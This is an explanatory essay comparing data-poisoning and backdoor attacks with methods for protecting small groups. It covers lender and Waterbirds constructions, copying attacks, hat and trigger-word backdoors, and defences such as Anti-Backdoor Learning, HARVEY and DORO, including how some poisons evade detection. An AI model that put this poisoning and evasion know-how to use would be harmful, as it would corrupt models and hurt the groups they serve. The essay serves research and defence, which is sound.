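Their attacker works under the malicious-noise model. A clean training set is drawn at random from the population, and each example is then selected at random with probability α. The attacker can replace the selected examples with anything, knowing the population, the learner and the whole clean training set. The learner receives only the corrupted set but has unlimited computing time. Under a stronger model, called nasty noise, the attacker can choose which examples to replace, so one who controls 1% of the data could remove every member of a group smaller than that. Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility results also hold against this stronger attacker.

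Their first theorem measures unfairness by demographic parity. The disparity of a classifier h is the gap between the rates at which it gives the two groups a positive prediction:

disparity(h) = | P(h = 1 | small group) − P(h = 1 | large group) |

This is a different measure from worst-group accuracy, and it takes no account of whether the predictions are correct.

The proof uses only four kinds of input, which in the lender example are four applicant profiles. The classifier receives an applicant's profile but not their group. P₁ is the large group's share, 1 − P₀, and η is α/(1 − α), which is slightly more than α. The two populations, or worlds, differ only in who has the two rare profiles.

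| Profile | Share of population | Who has it in World 1 | Who has it in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P₁ − η/2 | Large group, repays | Large group, repays |
| 2 | P₀ − η/2 | Small group, defaults | Small group, defaults |
| 3 | η/2 | Small group, repays | Large group, defaults |
| 4 | η/2 | Large group, defaults | Small group, repays |

The learner must choose between a classifier that approves profiles 1 and 3, which is right for every applicant in World 1, and one that approves profiles 1 and 4, which is right for every applicant in World 2.

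In World 1, the attacker turns half of the selected examples into defaulting members of the large group with profile 3, and the other half into repaying members of the small group with profile 4. World 2 would have produced the same records in the same proportions. Genuine records with profile 3 made up η/2 of the clean data, and a fraction 1 − α of them survive, which leaves α/2, the same share as the forged records with profile 3. In World 2, the attacker does the reverse.

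If α = 1%, P₀ = 5% and the file has 10,000 records, the lender should expect about 9,355 records with profile 1 and 445 with profile 2 in either world. The other 200 should include about 50 repayers and 50 defaulters with profile 3, and the same numbers with profile 4. Since the files have the same distribution, the learner picks each classifier with the same probability in both worlds. In at least one world, it therefore picks the wrong classifier at least half the time.

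The theorem states what that mistake costs. For any learner, there is a population and an attacker such that, with probability at least one half:

excess error ≥ min{ α/(1 − α), 2P₀P₁ }

excess disparity ≥ min{ α/(2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1 }

"Excess" means the amount above the better of the two classifiers. Both bounds hold however much data the learner has. The bound on error was already known from Kearns and Li, and the new part is that the same mistake also raises disparity, by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller. With α = 1%, the figures are:

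| Small group's share (P₀) | Excess error (points) | Disparity, right classifier (%) | Disparity, wrong classifier (%) | Excess disparity (points) | Wrong classifier's error on small group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 89.4 | 100 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

The last column isn't part of the theorem but follows from the construction. It shows that the small group loses accuracy as well as parity. The attacker makes the classifier wrong about members of the small group who amount to 0.5% of the population. That is a hundredth of a group that makes up 50% of the population, a tenth of a 5% group, and almost all of a 0.5% group.

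The right classifier is far from fair in the first two rows. With P₀ = 5%, it approves about 10% of the small group and over 99% of the large one, because most of the small group default in this invented population. The 10.6 points add to a disparity that was already very large, so the bound shows how much an attacker can add to unfairness, but not whether a fair classifier was available.

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that, on a different population, the attacker can make the learner return a classifier that is as accurate as any available but has an excess disparity of at least min{α/(2P₀), 1}. With α = 1% and P₀ = 5%, that is 10 points. A company that monitored only overall accuracy would see no sign of the attack, and Konstantinov and Lampert note that the bias could go unnoticed for a long time if the company doesn't record its users' group membership. They obtained similar bounds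 for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval. These bounds depend on the share of the population who both belong to the smaller group and deserve approval, so a group of moderate size can be just as exposed if few of its members qualify.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

Forged loan outcomes are false, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor can be impossible to identify even when nothing in the data is false. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. The hat worked as a trigger, even though a cat in a hat is a possible picture and its label was correct.

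An attacker can sometimes trigger a chosen prediction without altering the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which adding antlers made CIFAR-10 models predict "deer". The models had learned these features from ordinary data. They conclude that, without assumptions about what natural data looks like or how the attack works, detecting a backdoor is not a well-defined task.

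They then list the assumptions that existing defences make, and how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poisons that blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small or has some other simple form, which isn't true of a hat. One defence assumes that training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, but it can if the poisons are correctly labelled. Another type assumes that every feature the model needs appears in more samples than the attacker controls. This is unrealistic for rare groups, and it raises the separate question of how to limit the influence of any small set of samples.

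Khaddaj and colleagues' own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to the training set. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 models for each attack, in most cases on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores (20% in one setting). Across eight attack settings, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85% with the defence and 11% to 76% without it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

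Those results are good, but the assumption behind them is worrying for small groups. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more picture of it quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. When poisons made up 1.5% of the data, at least 85% of the images the defence removed must have been clean. The paper doesn't break accuracy down by group, so it is unclear whether rare kinds of image were worst affected.

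Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could install a working backdoor whose trigger rule is impossible in principle for a defender to reconstruct, much as nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. The attacker cannot do this if the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training then learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender who has as many correctly labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can run the same training and recover it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and unrecoverable.

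This doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because a defender who has only the suspect dataset doesn't know which examples carry the trigger. Examples labelled by whether they carry the trigger are outside information. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, such as Gradient Matching.

The examples of hats and antlers also give only limited support to the view that the goals are opposed in principle. A model that recognised cats in hats as cats and dogs in hats as dogs would resist the attack and handle the rare pictures equally well. It may be impossible to tell whether each hat picture was planted, but a developer could build that model without knowing, for example by collecting pictures of other animals in hats.

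### How much depends on the worst case

Konstantinov and Lampert describe their attacker and their type of analysis as mostly of theoretical interest. Their theorem is that for any learner, there is a population, a set of classifiers and an attacker that together defeat it. This is narrower than a general statement about fairness and poisoning, because the result depends heavily on the set of classifiers. If the set includes one that approves everybody, for instance, a learner can always return that one and achieve perfect parity against any attacker, though with poor accuracy.

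The four-profile construction is fragile even without such a trivial escape. Suppose the lender could also choose a classifier that approves profiles 1, 3 and 4. In either world, its only mistakes would be approving the large group's defaulters, who are about half a per cent of the population. Its excess disparity would be η/(2P₁), or about 0.5 points for both the 5% group and the 0.5% group, compared with 10.6 and 100 points respectively for the theorem's two classifiers. On the corrupted file, this classifier has the same measured error as the other two and a lower measured disparity, so a learner that considered both measures would choose it.

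The construction also depends on withholding group membership from the classifier. In every record with profile 3 or 4, genuine or forged, members of the small group repay and members of the large group default. A classifier given both the profile and the group would classify everyone correctly in both worlds. The restriction is realistic, because many lenders lack data on group membership or are legally barred from using it, but neither reason has anything to do with poisoning.

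The copying attack has neither of these weaknesses, because it defeats every possible classifier, including those that are given group membership. But it works only if both worlds are real possibilities, and background knowledge can rule one of them out. An attacker could copy all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set and label the copies "landbird". The copies would make up about 1.2% of the enlarged dataset. But that dataset also contains about a thousand waterbirds on water, and a learner that assumed a bird's species doesn't depend on the background could use those pictures to work out which label in each pair was true. The impossibility would still hold for a group whose correct labels can't be inferred from anyone else's, such as patients who respond to a drug in the opposite way to most people.

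Some worst-case limits on fairness hold even without an attacker. Than (2026) proved in *No-Free-Fairness* that for any learner and any finite amount of clean data, there is a population on which the expected ratio of the error rate outside a chosen subgroup to the rate inside it is at least one quarter, even though a perfect classifier exists. The denominator has a minimum value to keep the ratio finite. Equal error rates would normally give a ratio of 1, which also meets this bound, so the result is better evidence that some errors are unavoidable than that they must fall unequally. The difficult population can also change with the amount of data. Konstantinov and Lampert's bound, by contrast, holds for a fixed population even with unlimited data, so the loss in their theorem is due to the attacker.

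### A loss on both goals

The more basic problem for the view that the goals are opposed is that neither version of the theorem describes a trade of one goal for the other. In one version, each world has a classifier that is better on both accuracy and fairness, and the attacker succeeds by making the learner choose the one that is worse on both. A lender who learned which world was real would improve on both measures by switching classifiers. In the other version, the better classifier is just as accurate and less unfair.

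Konstantinov and Lampert's upper bounds point the same way. They consider cases where some classifier, h*, is the best available on both error and disparity. Their learner makes two shortlists from the corrupted data. One contains every classifier whose measured error is within about 3α of the lowest, and the other every classifier whose measured disparity is within about 2Δ of the lowest, where

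Δ = 2α/(P₀/3 + α)

The learner returns any classifier that is on both lists. Corruption can shift the measured values only by limited amounts, so h* is very likely to be on both lists, and any other classifier on both can't be much worse than h*. With enough data, the excess error is at most about 6α and the excess disparity at most about 4Δ, whatever the attacker does. As the attacker's share becomes small relative to the group, these limits shrink in proportion to the lower bounds. The same learner meets both limits, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to protect fairness.

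The guarantee is much weaker in practice than the phrase "matching bounds" suggests, because the constants are large. With α = 1% and two groups of equal size, the learner's excess disparity could be as high as 45 points, while the lower bound is 2 points. For a 5% group, the formula gives 300 points, which is no guarantee because disparity can't exceed 100. The upper bound is informative only if the small group's share of the data is more than 21 times the attacker's. The learner also needs to know α and P₀ in advance, or have good estimates of them.

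The upper bounds also assume that h* exists. This rules out a conflict of objectives from the start, so the bounds can't be evidence that no such conflict ever occurs. They show that when the goals are compatible on clean data, poisoning doesn't make them incompatible. There is a conflict of objectives for the mail filter that uses only subject lines, but poisoning didn't create it. There was none for the Waterbirds classifiers, since a model did well on both goals in the oracle run.

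Someone who thinks the goals are opposed can still make a subtler argument. In the example of the ten scans with a rare mark, suppose that the learner predicts "benign" for such scans with probability q. If the labels are genuine, it is wrong about these patients with probability 1 − q, and if an attacker forged them, the attack succeeds with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1 for every learner, so any policy that reduces one increases the other by the same amount. For a hospital that can't get more information, this trade-off is as strict as any conflict between goals, and the right q depends on how likely an attack is and which mistake is worse.

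However, both figures measure accuracy on scans with the mark, in two possible situations, only one of which is real. The hospital does not know which situation it is in, and once it does, its goals no longer conflict. Because the conflict comes from missing information, the hospital should spend its money on finding out more before it debates how to weigh one group's interests against security.

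A result about clustering illustrates how much information about small groups can survive in corrupted data. In *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that has to estimate the average of each group when an attacker may have added more points than the smallest group contains. The attacker can use those points to build false groups that look exactly like small genuine ones. Suppose there are three genuine groups, the smallest makes up 2% of the data, and the attacker controls 6%. The attacker can then add three false groups, each the size of the smallest genuine one. No learner that returns only three averages can be sure of including all the genuine groups, but one that returns six can.

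In general, the list must contain at least k + ε/w entries, where k is the number of genuine groups, ε is the attacker's share and w is the share of the smallest group. Dmitriev and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose list is not much longer than this when the groups are well separated, and which estimates each group's average about as accurately as the data allow. The small group's average can therefore be recovered despite the poisoning, as one entry on a short list. Identifying the genuine entries requires information from outside the dataset.

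## The view that the conflict comes from shared measures of difficulty

When an attacker copies a small group's records with the opposite labels, nothing in the data separates the forgeries from the genuine records. In the Waterbirds backdoor, by contrast, all the poisoned images had the same white square, so anyone who looked through the suspicious images could have picked them out in a few minutes. Just Train Twice and EPIc did not use the square, because both rely only on how the model responds to each image during training.

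On this view, the conflict arises because poisoning defences and methods for helping under-represented groups both pick out samples that are hard to learn. A poison and a rare image can look completely different and still be equally hard. A method that gives them the same score has to treat them alike, so the defence deletes both and the group method amplifies both. A method that measured something else, or made better use of the same score, might be able to protect the small group and stop the attack.

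### What the oracle runs imply

The best evidence for this view comes from the oracle runs of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues. In the ideal case with the Waterbirds backdoor, Just Train Twice used the same network and corrupted dataset as in the standard case. The only change was that it didn't amplify the poisons, and it produced an accurate model that resisted the attack. Since one model can do well on both goals, the goals don't conflict on this benchmark.

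Other settings gave similar results. In every ideal-case backdoor test that started from a pretrained network, average attack success was 1.3% or less. With ResNet-50, the larger network, worst-group accuracy reached 85.1%, close to the 86.7% that Just Train Twice achieved on unpoisoned data.

The oracle runs with EPIc support the same conclusion. When the team stopped EPIc from deleting rare images, the backdoor still failed almost every time, so deleting them had added almost nothing to security.

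Gradient Matching is a harder test because it left only about nine unaltered waterbirds on land to amplify in the ideal case. Even so, worst-group accuracy was about the same as in the standard case.

But the researchers told the method which samples were poisoned, so these runs don't show that a learner could have identified them itself. The runs would have given the same result if the conflict came from missing information, because a good model would exist and the learner would lack only the knowledge needed to find it. For this backdoor, the white squares suggest that the data contained that knowledge and the methods didn't use it.

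### What the theorem about loss proves

The proof by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues shows that, under their theorem's assumptions, loss separates poisons well from a legitimate small group, as long as the filter has an upper limit. However, they present the theorem as an impossibility result.

The setting has two classes and two backgrounds, which makes four groups. The attacker takes ordinary samples from the group that the first model has learned best and flips their labels. For each group, let p be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label. With two classes, flipping the label changes this average to 1 − p. Lemma 4.1 states that the poisons have a lower average than any legitimate group:

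1 − p_best < p_worst

The lemma assumes that p_best is higher than the average for the flipped version of any group, which means that p_best > 1 − p_worst. This is the conclusion rearranged, so the lemma is only useful if the assumption is realistic. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a realistic attacker can insert only a few samples. That is a reason to expect that the model won't learn the poisons, but the assumption can also fail because the model is confidently wrong about the small group. If p_best is 0.95 and p_worst is 0.03, the poisons average 0.05, which is higher than the small group's 0.03.

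On CelebA the assumption seems to hold, though not by much. Without poisons, the average loss was 0.07 for non-blond men and 1.90 for blond men. These losses imply average probabilities of at least 0.93 and 0.15, which add up to more than 1, as the assumption requires.

Theorem 4.2 extends the lemma from averages to individual samples. Let μ_c be the average probability for a legitimate group and μ_p the average for the poisons. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the two samples being compared are independent, and that both kinds of sample have the same standard deviation, σ. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

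σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a random sample from the legitimate group has a lower loss than a random poison with probability greater than 1 − ε.

The proof uses the midpoint between the two averages. If the poison's probability is below the midpoint and the legitimate sample's is above it, the poison must have the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls at least a given distance to one side of its average. The proof applies it once to each sample and multiplies the results.

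If the poisons average 0.05 and the small group averages 0.45, a gap of 0.4, then σ can be at most about 0.047 for ε = 0.1. This is strict, because most of the group's probabilities would have to lie within about ten percentage points of their average. The paper doesn't report how widely they vary. However, the condition is stricter than necessary. Applying the same inequality directly to the difference between the two probabilities would allow σ to reach about 0.094, or about 0.22 if both followed a normal distribution.

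The theorem does show that a rule fails if it amplifies every sample whose loss is above some threshold. Nearly all the poisons have higher losses than the small group, so any threshold low enough to include most of the group will include the poisons too. Just Train Twice uses a rule of this kind, since it copies everything the first model gets wrong.

Under the theorem's conditions, however, an upper cut-off on loss would separate most of the small group from most of the poisons, so the conflict there comes from the methods used. In the example, the midpoint is a probability of 0.25, or a loss of about 1.39. A method could amplify hard samples up to that loss and exclude everything above it. By the inequality in the proof, this would on average exclude at most about 5% of the small group and let through at most about 5% of the poisons, which is at most about three of the 56 waterbirds on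 land and two of the 47 poisons.

This doesn't give developers a working defence. They would have to place the cut-off without knowing either average, and the theorem covers only flipped labels on the best-learned group. An attacker who starts from images that the model classifies less confidently will produce poisons with lower losses, which may overlap with those of rare images. Backdoor poisons made from CelebA images of blond women, which had an average loss of 0.79 with the correct label, still succeeded 91% of the time.

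### A method with an upper cut-off

A method of this type existed before the theorem. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied distributionally robust optimisation without group labels, which concentrates training on the samples with the highest loss. It performed badly and erratically on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training samples, the method became accurate and stable. It got much worse again when they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels.

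Their method, DORO, sorts each batch of training samples by loss, ignores a chosen fraction with the highest loss, and concentrates on the hardest of the rest. In tests on COMPAS, CelebA and a set of online comments, it performed better and was more stable than the original method. Zhai and colleagues present this as a positive answer to the open question of whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

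That is encouraging for the view that better methods would resolve the conflict, but their outliers were natural errors and random label flips, not samples designed by an attacker. The cut-off also removes a fixed share of the data even if there is no attack. Ignoring the 1% of Waterbirds images with the highest losses, about 48 images, would remove almost exactly the poisons if they ranked highest. Without an attack, the same cut could remove most of the 56 waterbirds on land. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the COMPAS experiment, acknowledges the objection that high-loss samples are not necessarily outliers.

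### Defences that look for easy poisons

A defence can also avoid the conflict by looking for unusually easy samples instead of hard ones, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does when it searches for samples with unusually low loss. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily evade this search, because a backdoor needs a trigger that the model learns readily. If the trigger is hard to learn, the attack either becomes ineffective or needs many more poisoned samples.

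Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of average accuracy. Isolating a small fraction of the poisoned examples was enough because they all link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link from a few weakens it for the rest.

Later defences try to separate easy samples from suspicious ones more accurately. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, point out that some clean samples end up with losses as low as the poisons', so a fixed threshold can't split the data precisely. Their defence, HARVEY, trains a model to learn the backdoor. It starts from the half of the data with the lowest loss, unlearns the other half, and repeats this until the model responds to little except poisons. By then the model also flags most clean samples from the attacker's target class, so HARVEY needs a further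 step to recover them. That step would matter for a group like the waterbirds on land, which had the same label as the poisons.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, go further and train the final model only on samples for which the first model's predictions were uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes, and average it over many epochs. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned (or half of the target class, for the clean-label attack), the defence kept a little over half the images and almost none of the poisons. Attack success averaged 1.8% across eight attacks, compared with 25.6% for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 15.3% for HARVEY. Accuracy matched that of undefended training.

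Here the defence and the group method both favour difficult samples, which makes them seem compatible, but entropy depends only on the model's prediction, not on the label. The invented probabilities below show how much this matters for a two-class classifier.

| Image | Probability given to its label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Waterbird on land, model unsure | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
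| Waterbird on land, model confidently wrong | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.13 |
| Landbird on land, relabelled "waterbird" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |

A defence that kept only high-entropy images would keep the waterbird the model is unsure about and discard the poison, even though the model hasn't learned the poison. It would also discard the waterbird the model confidently mistakes for a landbird, which is the kind of image group methods are designed to rescue. Zhao and Wressnegger report that accuracy on each class stayed close to that of training on clean data, but they don't report results for rare groups within a class.

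The closest link between the two fields is a defence that began as a method for removing bias. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut, much as a water background is a shortcut for recognising waterbirds. They train a small model alongside the main one and combine their predictions during training:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + β log b)

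Here p is the main model's set of class probabilities, b is the small model's, β controls the small model's influence, and softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the small model has already learned the trigger, the combined prediction fits the poisoned sample's label, and the main model has little left to learn from that sample. If a rare sample contradicts the shortcut, the small model gets it wrong and the main model has to learn it. The developer then deploys only the main model.

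On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, this reduced the success of a backdoor based on trigger words from 97.8% to 10.0%, about the same as for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy barely changed (90.6% against 90.9%). The team also added ways of handling wrong labels, because backdoored sentences usually have them, unlike pictures of waterbirds on water. The review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that defences against backdoors and methods against misleading correlations could borrow from each other more widely.

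None of these results shows that small groups are safe. Zhao and Wressnegger found that Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.6% to 83.4%, and nobody knows which kinds of image accounted for the drop.

### Small attacks and correlated measures

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues object that defences that assume poisons are easy to learn would miss small attacks, whose poisons are hard to learn. A group method would then amplify those poisons and strengthen a weak attack. *Narcissus* (2022) offers some outside support. It describes a backdoor whose poisons, at 0.05% to 0.5% of the data, had losses similar to those of clean images and got past Anti-Backdoor Learning.

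The objection is a good one against using such a defence once, before the group method, but it is less convincing if the developer can use the defence again afterwards. By copying the poisons, Just Train Twice raises their share of the training images to roughly 10%, the level at which Li and colleagues found that backdoors are easy to learn. The copying that helps the attacker might therefore also expose the attack. Rare birds would be copied too, and a model might memorise them just as quickly, but they wouldn't share a trigger. No published experiment seems to have tried using the defence again after the group method.

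Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also argue that switching to another measure of difficulty won't help group methods, because most such measures are strongly correlated. That is plausible, but a strong correlation across a whole dataset is weak evidence that two measures agree on its hardest 2%. Suppose two measures both give 98% of samples a score of 0, and the rest are half poisons and half rare images. One measure gives the poisons 0.8 and the rare images 1.0, and the other does the reverse. The correlation between the measures is about 0.98, yet they rank poisons and rare images in opposite orders.

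Related measures of difficulty sometimes behave differently on poisons. Zhao and Wressnegger tested EL2N, which measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label. Choosing training images by this score kept the success rate between 2% and 6% for a backdoor that blends a faint picture into each image, but it failed against one that slightly warps the image. Cumulative entropy did better against the warping attack. Both attacks poisoned 5% of the data, so the results don't establish what would happen with a few hard poisons.

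Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues are inconsistent about how fundamental the problem is. They describe an "inherent tension" between the two kinds of approach, and suggest that the amplification of poisons "might be an inherent vulnerability" of group methods. But they also call the gap between the standard and ideal cases "an opportunity for better heuristics", and hope that others will develop heuristics that reconcile the two goals. These statements are compatible if "inherent" applies to methods that rely on difficulty. However, after trying to combine EPIc with Just Train Twice, they add that poisons and rare samples may be hard to distinguish without specific assumptions, such as that poisons contain detectable artefacts. The white squares in their own experiments were detectable artefacts, so the warning applies mainly to attackers who avoid leaving any.

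## The view that it depends on group size, attack and definition of fairness

The argument that the goals are opposed assumed an attacker who could copy a whole small group, and the argument for better methods relied mainly on poisons marked with a white square. Someone may accept both arguments but conclude that neither settles the general question. On this third view, the answer depends on the size of the group relative to the attacker's share of the data, on what the attacker can do, and on the definition of fairness, which can by itself change the loss from negligible to total.

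### What each definition costs in accuracy

Blum and colleagues consider a learner that must exactly satisfy a fairness requirement, measured on the corrupted data, and otherwise be as accurate as possible. They assume that some available classifier, h*, meets the requirement on clean data. They define the loss as how much the learner's error on real people exceeds that of h*.

If the learner can choose only from a fixed list of classifiers, the loss can be huge. Suppose the list contains h* and a classifier that approves everybody. A few forged records can make h* look slightly unfair, and the learner must then approve everybody. (Blum and colleagues attribute an accuracy loss of this size to Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem, but in that theorem the bound on lost accuracy is only about α, and it is the disparity that can become large.)

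Randomised classifiers avoid this problem. The learner takes a classifier h and chooses two probabilities, p and q, separately for each group:

with probability 1 − p, predict h(x); otherwise, approve with probability q

This lets the learner adjust a group's approval rate as much as needed without changing most decisions. Suppose that h* approves half of each group and that 100 of a lender's 10,000 applicants belong to a small community. An attacker adds 100 forged records of community members whom h* would reject. h* now approves only 50 of the 200 community records, or 25%. The learner can restore demographic parity by approving a random third of the community records that h* rejects, which brings the total to 100 of 200. If h* was always right, this causes about 17 mistakes among the community's real members and lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

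The randomised classifier in Blum and colleagues' proof differs from h* on at most 2α/(1 − α) of the population, or about 2% when α is 1%. Some loss of roughly this size is unavoidable even without a fairness requirement. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a learner can guarantee an error below ε on any data only if the rate of malicious noise is below ε/(1 + ε), so with 1% of the data corrupted, no learner can guarantee an error much below 1%.

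The lender example also shows a weakness in this result. The classifier satisfies parity on the corrupted file, but in reality it approves 67% of the community and 50% of everyone else. One community member in six gets a wrong decision, yet this barely lowers overall accuracy. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can stay optimal even when the attacker has destroyed almost all the information about the small group.

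Their results for other definitions vary widely. A loss of order α is at most a fixed multiple of α. A loss of order √α can be much larger. For example, when α is 0.01, √α is 0.1. A constant loss doesn't approach zero as α does.

| Definition | Requirement | Order of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | α |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities match actual frequencies within each group | α |
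| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among good applicants | √α |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among good applicants, and among bad ones | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Equal shares of good applicants among those approved | Constant |
| Minimax error | Lowest possible error rate in the group that does worst | Constant (informal argument only) |

The constant losses are derived for a small group no larger than the attacker's share of the data, so the group shrinks along with α. For equalised odds and predictive parity, the loss comes from the copying attack, and the fairness requirement spreads the damage to the large group. Under calibration, the learner can recalibrate each group separately, so forged records in one group need not affect predictions for the other.

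### Why equal opportunity falls in between

Equal opportunity is measured from records of which applicants are good, and an attacker can forge those records. Blum and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves 95% of one group's good applicants (a true-positive rate of 95%). An attacker raises the measured rate to 100% by corrupting a few records. To undo this, the learner would have to find the forged records, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. They suggest that it might be easier to raise the other group's rate from 95% to 100%.

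The formulas in their proof show that raising a rate this way does more harm than lowering one. The classifier can't distinguish the 5% of good applicants it misses from the bad ones it correctly rejects, so the learner can approve all the good applicants only by approving everyone (p = 1 and q = 1). To lower a rate from 100% to 95%, the learner only has to reject one in twenty approved applicants at random. An attacker therefore does more harm by making a group's high true-positive rate look too low.

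Blum and colleagues use such an attack to prove that a loss of order √α is sometimes unavoidable. With α = 1%, their small group makes up 10% of the population. Half of each group are good applicants, and a perfect classifier is available. The attacker controls about 100 of 10,000 records and changes them into small-group applicants who are labelled good but have the same profile as the group's bad applicants. About 495 of the group's genuine good applicants remain, so the perfect classifier appears to approve only 495 of 595 good applicants, or 83%. It still approves 100% of the good applicants in the large group.

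The learner can equalise the rates by approving all the small group's bad applicants, who are 5% of the population. Alternatively, it can reject 17% of the large group's good applicants, and those rejected make up about 7.6% of the population. Either way, corrupting 1% of the data lowers accuracy by at least five points.

Without a fairness requirement, the learner would make no mistakes here, because about 495 genuine bad applicants outnumber the 100 forgeries with the same profile. Enforcing equal opportunity on the corrupted data therefore reduces robustness, even though the perfect classifier is also fair.

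Overall accuracy falls most when the smaller group is of intermediate size. In the same construction, it falls by only about half a percentage point when that group makes up 1% of the population, because misjudging half of such a small group has little effect on the total. It falls by about one point when the two groups are equal in size, because 100 forgeries barely change the measured rate of a large group.

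### Minimax error and worst-group accuracy

Minimax error is the definition closest to worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the highest error rate of any group. In their introduction, Blum and colleagues list it among the definitions that let an attacker force a constant loss of accuracy. In their appendix, however, they discuss it only "briefly and informally", without a theorem or formal proof. They argue that if a group's share of the population is of order α, the attacker can always force a substantial error rate on that group.

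This is correct for a group no larger than the attacker's share, because the copying attack achieves it. But the argument concerns the group's own error and doesn't imply a constant loss of overall accuracy. A learner with separate classifiers for the two groups has no reason to make the large group's predictions worse, because that wouldn't reduce the small group's error. The overall loss can therefore stay close to the small group's share of the population. The argument also doesn't cover groups several times larger than the attacker's share. For worst-group accuracy, it supports only the conclusion that no learner can guarantee protection against an attacker who can match each of the group's records with a contradictory one.

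### Exact equality without an attacker

Some of the damage comes from requiring exact equality, which can increase errors even if nobody has tampered with anything. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where half of each group are good applicants. The lender bases its decision on a report about each applicant and can't see which group the applicant belongs to. If the report is wrong 1% of the time for both groups, the lender can follow it and satisfy equalised odds with a 1% error rate.

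Now suppose the report is always right for one group and wrong 2% of the time for the other. The average error is still 1%, but a rule that follows the report would approve 100% of good applicants in one group and 98% in the other. Only rules that ignore the report satisfy equalised odds exactly, and they are wrong half the time.

The errors in this example are random, and they affect the information the lender uses for each decision, not the training data. A lender that tolerated a gap of two points could follow the report and be wrong only 1% of the time. But with the same tolerance, the copying attack would still force an error rate of at least 48% on the large group under equalised odds.

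### Corruption outside the group

All the attackers so far placed their forgeries inside the small group. Real corruption often falls elsewhere, for example when one source of web data is unreliable, and the small group need not suffer from it. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, propose a standard for this case. Corruption may change a learner's average prediction for a group only as much as the corruption inside that group can account for. With high probability, the following must hold for every group C on a chosen list:

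| E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x in C)] | ≤ (L + D)/n + ε

Here p is the model trained on n clean records and p′ is the model trained on the corrupted data. The factor 1(x in C) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. L is the change in the number of positive labels in the group, D is the number of the group's records that the attacker added or removed, and ε is a small allowance.

Ordinary training can fail this standard badly. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the learner must give everyone the same prediction, "yes" or "no", and the labels are almost evenly split. Changing a few labels in one group can change the majority label and reverse the prediction for every other group.

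Hu and colleagues connect multigroup robustness to multiaccuracy, a fairness criterion that requires the average prediction for each group to match the group's average outcome. If an attacker leaves one group's records alone, multiaccurate models trained on the clean and the corrupted data both match that group's average outcome, so their average predictions for the group must be close. Conversely, Hu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a multigroup-robust learner that gets the overall average right must be multiaccurate. For this kind of corruption, fairness and robustness are therefore nearly equivalent.

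Their method adds a correction step to any trained model. The step finds a group whose average prediction is too high or too low, shifts the prediction for every member by ε in the right direction, and repeats until no group is off by more than ε. Each shift lowers the squared error on the training data by at least ε², so the process ends within 1/ε² rounds.

They tested this on 2018 census survey data from Louisiana, where the main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they changed some white men's labels from low to high income, logistic regression and a small neural network also made more biased predictions for white women, Black men and Black women. With the correction step, this bias stayed near zero and accuracy was about the same. The step also worked when they added relabelled records of white men from clusters of similar people that included white women.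 The correction made no difference to decision trees, which could already split the data by race and sex.

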